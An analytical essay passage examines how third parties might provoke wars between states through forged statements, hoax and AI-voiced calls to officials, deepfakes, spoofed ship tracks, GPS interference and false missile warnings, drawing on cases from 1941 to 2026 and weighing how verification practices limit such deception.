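Early on May 24, 2017, hackers posted invented remarks on the website of Qatar's state news agency and attributed them to the country's ruler, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani. In the remarks, he supposedly called Iran an "Islamic power" and praised the Palestinian group Hamas. Later that morning, similar text ran along the bottom of a video of a ceremony he had actually attended.

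Qatar says it sent alerts within 45 minutes, but Saudi government outlets kept broadcasting the quotations. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt banned Qatari media and, on June 5, cut diplomatic and trade ties with Qatar. They then made 13 demands, including that Qatar close the Al Jazeera television network.

That July, US intelligence officials said that the UAE had orchestrated the hack and that senior members of its government had discussed the plan the day before. The officials did not know whether the UAE had carried out the hack itself or hired someone. Their account appears in *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*, a Washington Post story reprinted by The Independent. The UAE called the story false. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Qatari website, leading to diplomatic rift* (2017) lists the UAE as the suspected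 sponsor but relies on the same report. The public case therefore rests largely on unnamed officials describing intelligence that outsiders have not seen.

The quotations probably did not fool the governments that acted on them. *Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (2018), published by Qatar's Government Communications Office, calls them a pretext. Qatar has an interest in that view, but the US State Department also suggested that the dispute was really about older regional grievances. The same Gulf neighbours had fallen out with Qatar over similar accusations in 2013. If the American officials were right, the UAE gave itself and its partners an excuse for something they already wanted to do. It is unclear whether the Saudis knew that the excuse was false.

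### Why some of the deceptions worked

The deceptions that people acted on usually fitted what they already believed or wanted. The best test of this comes from 1967, because Moscow had made much the same accusation before. According to Ginor, Israel counted at least eight such warnings before the last one. A warning in October 1966 led to a United Nations investigation that found nothing to support it, and no war followed. By May 1967, the April air strikes and the Israeli prime minister's threats had made the same claim far easier to believe. The October warning may also have encouraged Egypt and Syria to sign the defence pact that later put Nasser under pressure to respond.

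A victim who is ready to believe the worst may also be close to fighting anyway, which makes the effect of the deception hard to measure. Karsh (2017), in *An Inevitable Conflict*, says that another Arab–Israeli war was "a foregone conclusion" by the time the warning arrived. This may be too strong, since Nasser still had choices to make. His decision to close the gulf, nine days after the warning, did more to bring on the war than his first troop movements. The warning helped to start the crisis, but Moscow could not control what Nasser did next.

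Lack of time to check information, which Johnson's scenarios emphasize, does not explain these cases. Twenty-three days passed between the Soviet warning and the Israeli attack, and twelve between the Qatar hack and the break in relations. Extra time does little to help a government that does not want to find out it is wrong. But none of these governments had to decide within minutes whether missiles were coming, so the cases provide little evidence about how leaders would behave under such pressure.

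The methods were also crude, and AI would not have made much difference to a victim who was already willing to be fooled. Better fakes could matter more against a sceptical government, or one that investigates before it acts.

Few of the cases involved two great powers. The 1941 map concerned the United States and Germany, which were already shooting at each other. Pakistan and Israel both had nuclear weapons in 2016, but their dispute ended after a message was deleted. The most dangerous outcome came in 1967 and involved the Soviet Union, which had spread the false warning. Bar-Noi recounts that on June 10, as Israeli forces advanced into Syria, Moscow threatened military action unless Israel stopped within hours. Washington pressed Israel, which ended its offensive that evening. The false warning about a regional dispute had helped bring about a Soviet threat to the United States within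 a month.

### The cases nobody knows about

The known cases of catalytic deception are a poor sample because they include only those in which someone was caught, talked or left traces that investigators could follow. A deception that worked perfectly would look like an ordinary war between two states, and one that failed quietly might leave only a forged document in a classified file. The bombers working for Israel might have stayed hidden for longer if a device had not caught fire in a man's pocket. Citizen Lab's *Burned After Reading*, which examines another network of fake websites that it describes as aligned with Iran, shows how hard such operations are to investigate even after someone has found them.

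People sometimes make the opposite mistake and see a plot where there was only a blunder. The Wilson Center's *New Evidence on the Origins of the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* describes how Ginor and Bar-Noi drew opposite conclusions from versions of the same Brezhnev speech. A longer list of suspected deceptions would probably include some honest errors.

Nuclear wars are different, because nobody could have missed one. The number that a third party has started is certainly zero, but it is not clear how much comfort to take from that without knowing how often anyone has tried. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, then:

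chance that n attempts all fail = (1 − p)ⁿ

If there had been five serious attempts, each with a 45% chance of success, there would still be about a 5% chance that all five failed. With a hundred attempts, the chance that all failed would be roughly the same if each had only a 3% chance of success. A hundred failures would therefore be strong evidence that such a war is hard to start, while five would be weak evidence. If nobody has ever seriously tried, the record cannot show how hard it would be, though it would give some support to Kahn's view that governments find the idea too dangerous to attempt.

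## Fabricated speech, video and documents

AI-generated forgeries can be much less crude than earlier ones. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, point out that for the first time, nearly anyone in a conflict can generate realistic audio, video and text of an opponent's leaders.

A convincing fake still has to influence someone who can order troops to move or missiles to fire. It can do this in three ways, each with different obstacles. It can go straight to an official as a call or message, enter the reports that intelligence analysts write, or spread in public until a leader sees it or feels forced to respond.

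### Calls and messages to officials

When a foreign minister calls, an official's staff can ask the embassy to confirm the call, or hang up and ring back on a known number. Neither step requires skill at spotting fake voices. Hoaxers have still got through, and for a long time they did so without AI. *Playing Telephone* (Walker, 2022) lists about twenty successful hoax calls to leaders and other senior figures between 2003 and 2022. Vovan and Lexus, a Russian comedy duo who deny rumoured ties to Russian intelligence, made most of them. In March 2022 they reached Britain's defence secretary, Ben Wallace, after a supposed aide at the Ukrainian embassy emailed one government department, which forwarded the message to the Ministry of Defence. Each office may have assumed that the other had checked the message.

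That November, a missile hit a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. The same night, Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, took a call from a man with a fake French accent who claimed to be Emmanuel Macron. The recording lasts seven and a half minutes, according to TVN24's *President Duda spoke with Russian prankster for over 7 mins*. Duda told the caller that the missile was "Russian-produced" and had come from "somewhere in the east". Notes from Poland's *Polish president duped by prankster pretending to be Macron* (2022) also reports his office's statement that he noticed the caller's odd manner and ended the conversation. The call had no known effect on Poland's response, but the caller reached the president of a NATO country within hours of an explosion on NATO territory. The same pranksters had already fooled Duda in 2020 by posing as the UN secretary-general.

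AI lets an impostor convincingly imitate a person's voice and, more recently, their face. In mid-June 2025 someone imitated the voice of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to try to reach three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor through the messaging app Signal. The impostor left two voicemails and sent a text inviting a third person to talk. The aim was probably to get information or access to accounts, according to a State Department cable quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Rubio impersonator used AI in calls to foreign ministers* (2025). *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) reports that one official called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". The department sent its warning to embassies on July 3, more than two weeks after the messages. The delay did no known harm, but a military crisis could begin and end in that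 time.

A year later, the pranksters Vovan and Lexus fooled Deividas Matulionis, the Lithuanian president's security adviser, by posing as Rustem Umerov, the head of Ukraine's national security council, in a call. Matulionis confirmed the call, said that AI had probably imitated Umerov's voice, and insisted that he had disclosed nothing secret, according to Nasha Niva's *Lithuanian President's Advisor Falls Victim to Russian Pranksters*. He already knew what Umerov sounded like, according to RazomUA's *AI Voiced Umerov, and an Advisor Believed It*, which dates the call to May 2026. The pranksters made the call public in July. They also called the Estonian president's security adviser.

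Their most successful call was to Thanos Dokos, national security adviser to the Greek prime minister, who spoke to a fake Umerov on live video. "I could see him, the way I see you now," he later said in a television interview reported by To Vima. The Greek government blamed "highly advanced artificial intelligence technology". Vovan replied that they had simply emailed Dokos's office from a Gmail account and received an answer. Both explanations may be right, since an ordinary email would have been enough to arrange the call, and a realistic face would have kept Dokos talking.

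The call also shows how impostors could leave a government believing that it had privately warned a rival when it hadn't. A Ukrainian drone had recently turned up off the Greek island of Lefkada, and the impostors suggested that it could happen again. Dokos answered that Greece's reaction "would be very strong", thinking that he was warning Ukraine. In a more serious crisis, a government that made the same mistake might take its rival's next move as deliberate defiance.

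Every identified alias in Walker's list is that of someone friendly or neutral toward the person called. Officials are probably less guarded with friends, whereas a call between hostile governments would normally involve aides, interpreters and much preparation. A provoker would therefore face fewer checks if it posed as an ally with alarming news about the other target power. But the official could still ask an intelligence service whether the news was true.

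### Fakes that reach intelligence analysts

In an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Herbert Lin, whose 2012 article defined catalytic escalation, argues that synthetic content can shape early assessments and crisis briefings, often with more impact than traditional intelligence (excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project, *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment*, 2026). *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) recounts his view that AI could also overload analysts and leave them less time to reach a judgment. The claim about impact is a strong one, given that Lin's three scenarios are hypothetical and no publicly known case shows a deepfake outweighing secret sources in a government's assessment of an attack.

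Analysts normally ask where evidence came from, whether the source was in a position to know, and whether anything independent supports it. These questions are especially hard to answer for a forged document. Whoever forged the 1941 map of South America needed a story about a German courier and a car crash to explain how the British had obtained it. AI can write a fluent military order in almost any language, but someone still has to explain how an outsider obtained it.

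Agreement between sources is good evidence only if the sources are independent. If three independent sources each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%. If all three rely on the same video, and it has a 20% chance of being fabricated, the chance that all three are wrong is still 20%, although an analyst may think they confirm each other. AI makes this mistake more likely because it can produce supporting photographs, posts and news reports as easily as the original fake.

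In May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, a fake audio clip circulated of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, describes it as one of many AI fakes, including invented footage of strikes and false satellite images. An Indian analyst could not have ignored the clip, because a real alert would have been too important to miss. But a real alert would probably have left other signs, such as unusual movements or changes in military communications. Beaty argues that these fakes could have raised the risk of escalation before fact-checkers exposed them. There is no public evidence that either government acted on the recording.

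Russia has also used fakes to support a story it told openly. In October 2022 it alleged that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Polina Sinovets, as summarised by Drollette, argues that Moscow backed this up with deepfakes and other disinformation. By this account, Russia wanted to prepare an excuse for using a tactical nuclear weapon, and hoped to deter attacks while it withdrew 20,000 to 30,000 troops across the Dnipro River. Russia was fighting the war itself, so this was not a catalytic plot. NATO governments also knew that the claim came from Russia and could judge it accordingly, whereas a catalytic provoker would try to hide the source.

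Most of the publicly known experience with checking this kind of material comes from investigators outside government. Sam Dubberley's team at Human Rights Watch verifies images of possible war crimes, and he says deepfakes have not changed how it does so. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* quotes him as saying, "While it doesn't affect our investigations, it slows us down." Government analysts have secret sources that his team lacks, but they may have less time to use them.

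### Public fakes and pressure on leaders

A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers broke into the website of the news channel Ukraine-24, and a deepfake appeared in which President Volodymyr Zelensky urged Ukrainians to surrender. In 2023 hackers broke into broadcasts in Russian border regions and aired a false announcement of martial law by Vladimir Putin. In both cases a real news outlet made the fake more believable. But each fake impersonated a president who could publicly contradict it. Ukraine went on fighting, and neither fake is known to have changed government policy.

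The Iran war of 2026 produced fakes on a far larger scale, which drew hundreds of millions of views, according to BBC Verify findings relayed in TechBriefly's *U.S.-Iran conflict sees record-breaking deepfake content* (2026). One AI video of missiles striking Tel Aviv appeared in more than 300 posts and had tens of millions of views. Some of the most effective material did not need AI. In *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire*, Duke (2026) found that a clip of the USS Abraham Lincoln on fire seems to have come from the video game Arma 3 and had first appeared online on June 23, 2025, during an earlier war between Iran and Israel.

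When Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, US Central Command quickly denied it, writing on X on March 1, 2026, the second day of the war, that the missiles "didn't even come close". Other videos of the supposed attack kept circulating, including one that Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Prove Iranian Missile Struck Or Sunk USS Abraham Lincoln* (2026) examined after the denial.

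Footage of the burning carrier also reached Donald Trump. Later that month, he said he had called a general to ask why the ship looked as if it was burning down. The general told him that it was not burning and that nobody had fired a bullet at it, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier*. Coast FM's *Trump fooled by fake AI video* gives much the same account. Both rely on Trump's own version, and it is not clear which video he saw or when.

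This episode is only partly reassuring. The fake reached the one person who can order an American nuclear strike, and a phone call was enough to show that it was false. But this fake was easy to check, because the US Navy knows whether one of its own carriers is on fire. No general could say as quickly whether a video of Chinese commanders planning an attack was genuine. A government can check a fake about its own forces much more easily than one about its rival's intentions, so a provoker would have every reason to fake the rival's intentions.

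Even a leader who knows that a video is false can come under pressure from people who believe it. If the video shows an atrocity, for example, a president who urges patience might look weak or dishonest. But it is hard to predict whether the public will push for escalation or restraint. A fake picture of a burning ship might make some Americans want revenge and others want to bring the navy home. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* argues that Iran spread fakes exaggerating American losses to weaken public support for the war.

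None of these fakes is known to have changed a government's decision about the use of force or brought two states close to war. The Rubio calls led to a warning to diplomats, the Greek call led to demands for an adviser's resignation, and the fake of the burning carrier led to a phone call. The clearest official reaction to a fake about another nuclear power is still the Pakistani defence minister's tweet in 2016, and a badly written article was enough to provoke it. Governments keep their crisis deliberations secret, so smaller effects may have gone unnoticed.

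### How well people and software spot fakes

One analyst told PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, that fabricated war images are becoming "harder for seasoned experts to identify". PolitiFact showed that one carrier video was fake by comparing it with photographs of the real ship, which has a different structure. This method works well for a famous ship but is less useful for a recording of an unfamiliar officer in an unfamiliar room. Matulionis's experience suggests that even knowing a person's voice is no longer much protection.

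The Brookings analysis estimated roughly how often people now suspect AI, using data from Community Notes, a system in which users of X add corrections or context to one another's posts. At the time of the 2024 US election, about 1.5% of notes mentioned AI-generated content. By the spring of 2026 the share was 7–8%, with more than 5,000 such notes since the war began. Some of these suspicions were wrong, so the figures do not measure how many posts were fake. The share of all notes that users rated helpful fell over the same period. Beaty cites research suggesting that a viral post can get half of its total engagement in under two hours, so a correction often arrives after most people have seen the original.

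Software also mistakes authentic material for fakes. During the war Grok, the chatbot built into X, flagged videos of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as deepfakes, which fed rumours about where he was. Brookings notes that detection tools vary in quality and that some amateur investigators used them to "disprove" authentic images.

Even a fairly good detector would raise many false alarms if most of the material it checked was real. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine videos. If 50 out of 1,000 videos are fake, it flags 45 fakes and misses five. It also flags 95 of the 950 genuine videos, so about two-thirds of its warnings are wrong. An intelligence service could use such a tool to decide what to examine first, but it would be foolish to treat the result as proof.

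### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, it becomes easier to dismiss real evidence as fake. Researchers call this the liar's dividend, because the person who benefits most is often someone with something to hide. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, fact-checkers expected old, recycled pictures but instead found people calling authentic photographs fake, including one of a corpse in the rubble in Tehran that some claimed was from Syria. AI videos followed within a day, according to *The first AI war* by EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers.

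After a strike killed more than a hundred girls at a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, some opposition media and Iranians abroad dismissed real images of the victims as AI-generated or recycled. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, a human rights organisation, told the Reuters Institute that those dismissing the images relied on remarks such as "the lighting is too good". Fact-checkers later confirmed that the images were authentic, but by then the accusation had spread widely.

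Trump has made the accusation as well. In the same month that he described the false carrier video that had alarmed him, he wrote that Iran's "Kamikaze Boats" did not exist and that images of them were false, in a post preserved by the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Reuters had verified images of explosive-laden Iranian boats that appeared to attack two tankers and killed at least one crew member, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation*.

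Suppose officials in a crisis think there is a 5% chance that a rival is preparing to attack, and then see footage of its missile launchers leaving their bases. Suppose also that such footage would appear in 90% of cases where an attack was coming. If it would appear only 1% of the time when no attack was coming, the footage raises their estimate to about 83%. If fakes become so common that it would appear 20% of the time without an attack, the estimate rises only to about 19%.

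This makes a provoker's fake less useful, because the victim has less reason to retaliate. But a government facing a real attack might also lose time wondering whether the evidence is genuine. If the accused state tries to reassure its rival with a video of its launchers parked in their garages, the rival may suspect that the video is fake too. Johnson's more hopeful endings depend on the accused state getting a message through in private. After the Umerov calls, even a live conversation might not be enough unless both sides trusted the line.

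Whether this doubt makes war less likely depends on what governments do while they are unsure. If they wait, they have time to investigate. But a government that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may put its forces on alert, which could set off the spiral of precautions that Kahn described.

### Deepfakes and nuclear warning

*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), a December article in Foreign Affairs, gives the most direct warning about deepfakes and nuclear war. It starts from the fact that the United States and Russia both keep forces ready to launch on warning, which gives a leader only minutes to judge whether an attack has begun. An American land-based missile can reach its target within half an hour, and nobody can recall it. The president can order its launch without consulting anyone.

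Dumbacher then describes how American officials would try to confirm a warning. They might study satellite data on foreign bases, but also foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and news reports, where a deepfake could mislead them. They would have to decide very quickly what to pass on to the president, who might already have seen the fake on a phone. In Dumbacher's examples, a deepfake makes an American leader mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on US allies.

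The article also covers accidents in which AI in the warning system raises a false alarm of an attack. Dumbacher's remedies include keeping AI out of early warning, labelling AI-generated intelligence, and requiring time to check the information behind a nuclear decision. Dumbacher argues that "accuracy should take precedence over speed" because American forces could survive an attack and strike back.

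The argument's weak point is the step from believing a video to believing that missiles are on their way. A fake speech by Putin would not trigger American satellites or radars, and if they detected no missiles, officials would have time to check the speech. The president could wait in any case, since US policy allows a delay until after a weapon has landed. Both of Dumbacher's examples involve real military activity that a deepfake makes look worse. That is more plausible than a video starting a nuclear war by itself, but a provoker would have to time the deepfake to coincide with the activity.

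The sceptic Habgood-Coote (2023) argues more broadly, in the philosophy paper *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, that recordings have never been trustworthy just because they look real. The paper stresses the social norms around recordings and the long history of doctored photographs. Another sceptic, Wilde (2025), argues in *Pyrite or Panic?* that protection against deepfakes depends more on better institutions than on technology. The carrier story fits this view, because Trump took a general's word that the ship was not burning even though he had seen what looked like the ship on fire.

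Governments do have sources that the public lacks, and for a crisis that lasts days this seems to me a strong reply.

It is weaker when a leader distrusts those sources. Dumbacher warns that policymakers may believe what they see on their own devices rather than an intelligence assessment. Ordinary screening failed both Duda and Dokos before any expert could help them.

The sceptics' other claim, that fakes lose their force once exposed, is only partly right. The false carrier clip from June 2025 circulated again more than eight months later and reached a new audience. A provoker would need a fake to last only until the victim had retaliated. Most governments would probably find the truth in time if they had days to investigate, but if they had only minutes, they would depend mainly on their satellites and radars. A fake video would be far more dangerous if those seemed to confirm it.

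## False sensor readings and satellite images

To back a false story with sensor readings, a provoker has to fool the sensors its victim trusts, and those are usually the hardest to reach. The easiest targets are ship-tracking data and satellite navigation, followed by commercial satellite images and public maps, then military radar, and finally the satellites that detect missile launches.

### Warships that were somewhere else

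Large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio so that other ships can avoid them. Public websites collect these broadcasts, known as AIS (automatic identification system) data, and plot them on a map. AIS does not verify the broadcasts, so a false one can make a ship appear on the map where there is none. A camera, a radar or a satellite image of the same spot will show that the ship is not there.

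In February 2021 these maps showed nine Swedish naval vessels, apparently on manoeuvres, but the navy said the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* explains how an analyst found a pattern in the false tracks that genuine broadcasts lacked, then searched a worldwide database for it. Nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, had tracks with the same pattern between August 2020 and July 2021. Satellite images confirmed that the tracks of 15 ships from seven countries were false. One set of tracks showed the British carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other large warships sailing together off Ireland, but none of them appeared in a satellite image from the same day. The other tracks are suspected to be false but unconfirmed, in many cases because no satellite passed over at the right time.

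Some of the tracks would have been serious provocations if real. They showed 11 warships from NATO and allied countries entering Russian waters near Kaliningrad and Murmansk, or disputed waters around Crimea. They also showed two Russian warships entering the waters of Ukraine and Poland.

On June 18 and 19, 2021, ship-tracking sites falsely showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen leaving Odessa and sailing to within two nautical miles of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. Euronews (2021) reported that a live webcam showed both ships docked in Odessa, roughly 300 km away. On June 23 the Defender did sail through waters that Russia claims off Crimea, and Russia said it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites* describes another false voyage that appeared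 on the sites soon afterward, by an American destroyer that had never left port.

Nobody has publicly established who made the tracks. RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender* notes that people usually associate this kind of deception with Russian electronic warfare, but it offers only guesses about the motive, which might have been mischief or an attempt to build up evidence that the two ships had hostile intentions. A third party could also have been responsible, since the tracks made both sides appear to be trespassing, but there is no other evidence that one was.

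The false tracks were probably least likely to fool the Russian navy, whose own radar would have shown no NATO warships off Sevastopol. The public, journalists and distant governments had no such radar. False tracks become more dangerous when a real ship is nearby. Global Fishing Watch points out that if the Defender had not been broadcasting its position on June 23, a false track could have shown it closer to shore or manoeuvring threateningly. Britain would then have had to dispute the details of a real encounter.

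### Interference with satellite navigation

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of several satellites' signals, which are faint when they reach the ground. Jamming drowns out the signals, so the receiver loses its position, while spoofing gives it a wrong position that may look normal. Radar, landmarks, radio beacons and inertial navigation, which tracks a vehicle's movements, can reveal the error.

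Both kinds of interference are now routine around the Baltic. A Polish monitoring station recorded long disruptions across all satellite navigation bands on about 70% of days in May and June 2026 and on 63% of the first 19 days of August (Galka Reczko, 2026, *Phones, drones and ships running blind as GPS malfunctions across Poland*). Polish experts place the main sources in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Lithuania says the number of spoofing antennas there has grown from a few at the start of 2025 to several dozen, with a reported range of up to 450 km. Shipboard measurements in 2025 also showed a shift from jamming alone to a mix of jamming and spoofing (GPS World, *New GNSS interference report released*).

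Establishing who caused a particular incident is harder. *140 flyg tappade GPS över Nordsjön* (Wallenrud, 2026) reports that about 140 passenger aircraft lost GPS over the North Sea during a 19-minute disruption on November 9, 2026. A Russian warship was reportedly escorting three sanctioned cargo ships through the area while NATO forces followed, and a former British naval officer suspected that the warship had been jamming Western surveillance. The founder of Hexbird, which mapped the disruption, said the data could neither confirm nor rule out any particular culprit.

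Less than two weeks later, interference spread over the Stockholm area and the Åland islands. The flight-tracking service Flightradar24 estimated that it had affected 40–50% of aircraft flying to and from Stockholm's main airport, though Sweden's air navigation service reported no problems at the airport (Andersen, 2026, *I Sverige registrerede man store mængder GPS-jamming i weekenden*). *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that a Danish naval officer pointed to Russia, while an analyst suspected a ship in the Baltic that had switched off its tracker. Both could be right. Ukraine had struck a Russian cargo ship in the Gulf of Finland that weekend, which might have given Russia a reason to jam. But the Swedish transport agency would not name a foreign state without concrete evidence (BlackSeaNews, *Естонія, Швеція та Фінляндія зіткнулися зі збоями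 GPS*).

A third party that interfered with navigation in the Baltic could expect many people to blame Russia. But governments there have faced interference for years without treating it as an act of war, and crews have learned to manage without GPS. A ferry captain quoted in Walsroder Zeitung's *GPS-Störungen auf der Ostsee nehmen zu* (2026) said that traditional navigation still matters. Another weekend of interference would probably lead to little more than further protests.

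Spoofing would be more dangerous if it led a real ship or aircraft across a border. The crew would believe they were in the right place, and the other side's radar would correctly show an intruder. Checking that radar against other sensors would only confirm the incursion. Military crews have some protection against this. When a Spanish jet carrying the defence minister encountered interference near Kaliningrad in September 2025, it detected the attempt and flew on using its backup systems.

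### Satellite images and public maps

Most satellite pictures record reflected sunlight, but radar satellites send out their own pulses and can take images through cloud. A false image might show damage, a vehicle or a building that isn't there, and the best check is another satellite's picture of the same place at about the same time. Crowd-sourced maps are easier to falsify because they only collect what contributors report. Anyone checking them has to look for the evidence behind each entry.

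Satellite images can be faked without AI, as Russia did in 2014 after a Malaysian airliner was shot down over Ukraine, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026). In a 2021 research project, the geographer Bo Zhao and colleagues showed that AI could turn a map of Tacoma, Washington, into false satellite images in the style of Seattle or Beijing. Fakes circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 and became much more common in the Iran war of 2026.

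Early in that war the Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper with links to the state, posted "before" and "after" images of what it called a destroyed American radar in Qatar. The "before" picture showed a US naval base in Bahrain, and someone had used AI to add the damage. One clue was a row of cars parked in exactly the same positions in both images (Chopra (2026), *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*). Google's detection tool also found a watermark left by Google's AI. But Iran had struck the base in Bahrain, and genuine images showed damage there (AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*). Someone who knew about the attack would have had less reason to doubt the fake.

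Another fake image from the same week was presented as the wreck of an American early-warning radar in Qatar, although the real installation looks quite different (Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*). The United States would know without a photograph whether its own radar was working. Russia or China might be less sure, but both could check with their own satellites.

In July 2026 Google added a feature to Google Earth that generated satellite images from typed descriptions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) shows a fake Russian missile silo that its author made next to a real one. Google temporarily withdrew the feature on July 31 after a backlash. The article argues that such images are unlikely to start wars on their own and would not fool another country's military intelligence. It raises greater concern about public panic and about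 the outside analysts who depend on services like Google Earth.

This seems right for the great powers, and it weakens Johnson's scenario in which false images of mobile missile launchers lead to a pre-emptive strike. Still, a fake launcher is harder to disprove than a fake silo, because a new picture of an empty field could mean that the launcher has driven away. The victim would need a picture taken at nearly the same time, or other evidence of where the launcher was.

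Governments and analysts without their own satellites have to trust whoever sells them images, and those images may be doctored. The Federation of American Scientists once bought an altered picture of a Dutch air base from a Dutch company. Sellers can also cut off access during a war. By April 6, 2026, Planet Labs was indefinitely withholding all its images of the Middle East from the public at the US government's request, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). The restriction was meant to keep the images from being used for targeting, but it also made false images harder to disprove.

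### Military radar

A radar sends out radio pulses and measures the echoes, which reveal an object's direction, distance and speed. The system can give a false reading by showing an object that isn't there or misidentifying a real one. A second radar elsewhere, a heat sensor or a pilot sent to look could expose the mistake.

Outsiders have much less access to military radar than to public data. To falsify its readings, they would need specialized equipment within range of the radar or access to the network that carries the readings. Mainly capable militaries could use such equipment, and any transmitter they used could reveal its position.

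An air-defence system or its operators can misidentify real aircraft even when no one is trying to deceive them. Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the American Patriot system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though people were supervising it. A provoker might therefore not need to invent an object if it could cause confusion about a real one.

### Four false missile warnings

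Missile-warning satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engines and can report a launch almost at once. Ground radars usually can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. No outsider is publicly known to have deceived these satellites, so the best evidence of how a false warning might unfold comes from accidents.

On November 9, 1979, screens at American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Training data simulating an attack had entered the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers then checked the radars and satellites directly and found that they had detected nothing.

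The following June, a faulty computer chip put false missile counts on American screens. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing erratically, the displays differed between command posts, and the sensors again showed no attack.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Stanislav Petrov judged the alarm to be false. He knew that the system was new, and he doubted that the United States would begin a war with only five missiles. Soviet ground radars never detected any missiles. Messmer notes that Petrov was officially reprimanded for not following protocol.

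On January 25, 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. It looked enough like a submarine-launched missile that the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the warning had not reached the radar crews. Within minutes, further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Experts still disagree about how dangerous the incident was.

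People stopped these alarms by looking for evidence beyond the first warning, but they also had some luck. None of the alarms came during a crisis as tense as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and the false attacks in 1980 and 1983 had odd features that made officers suspicious. A state trying to provoke a war would try to avoid obvious oddities and could choose a more tense moment.

### Why two sensors must agree

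American missile warning relies on a rule called dual phenomenology, under which officers look for confirmation from two sensors that work on different physical principles. An infrared satellite detects heat and a ground radar detects radio echoes. Sunlight on a cloud might cause a false alarm from the satellite, but it won't produce a radar echo that moves like a missile.

Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm once in 1,000 cases. The chance that both do so in the same case is:

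chance of a joint false alarm = chance that the first is wrong × chance that the second is also wrong

If the two sensors are fully independent, the chance that both give a false alarm is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. In a system that assesses 1,000 cases a year, one sensor would give about one false alarm a year, while both would give a false alarm on the same case about once in 1,000 years.

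Now suppose both readings pass through the same data link or software, which causes one-tenth of each sensor's false alarms and always triggers both sensors at once. The chance of a joint false alarm rises to about 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 10,000, which is roughly one false alarm a decade. If the shared part causes every false alarm, the joint rate is one in 1,000, and the second sensor offers no protection.

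The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from shared parts of this kind. The satellites and radars were working, but the computers and communications equipment that handled the warnings were not. Officers found the mistake because they could check the sensors directly. If they had seen only the combined result, it would have been much harder to find.

These figures apply to accidents. A provoker that could reach both sensors, or the link between them, would try to make them fail together, so the million-to-one figure would not describe its chances. Under the rule, it would still have to do more work and avoid leaving signs that the readings came from the same source.

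The rule can confirm that a missile exists, but not who fired it or why. This limit matters for catalytic war because a third party could launch a real missile from a submarine. The satellite and the radar would both correctly detect it, but the victim might still blame the wrong country.

### What AI changes

Modern militaries combine data from many sensors into one picture, a process called sensor fusion. Johnson noted for the Modern War Institute that the US Navy has reported being overwhelmed by data from its systems. AI can sort this data quickly, but if the software shows only one conclusion, its users may not notice that one sensor's data conflicts with the rest.

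Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, worries about errors that spread from one system to another, both in nuclear warning and well beyond it (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). An AI model might mislabel a vehicle in a surveillance image, and a second system might treat the label as a fact. A summary might then reach the president without anyone knowing that AI had been involved. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he considered its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain".

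Training data is also scarce, because there have been few nuclear crises for a model to learn from. Messmer argues that a system trained on other kinds of crisis could miss or misread the signals. It is also difficult to explain how a neural network reached its answer, so an officer has less to go on when deciding whether to believe it. Petrov knew that his system had reported five missiles, and he could consider whether anyone would attack with so few.

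AI could also make deception harder. It can compare thousands of ship tracks with satellite images, or notice that two supposedly separate pictures have the same source. In the search for false warship tracks, an automated query found cases that people would probably have missed, and satellite images then confirmed some of them.

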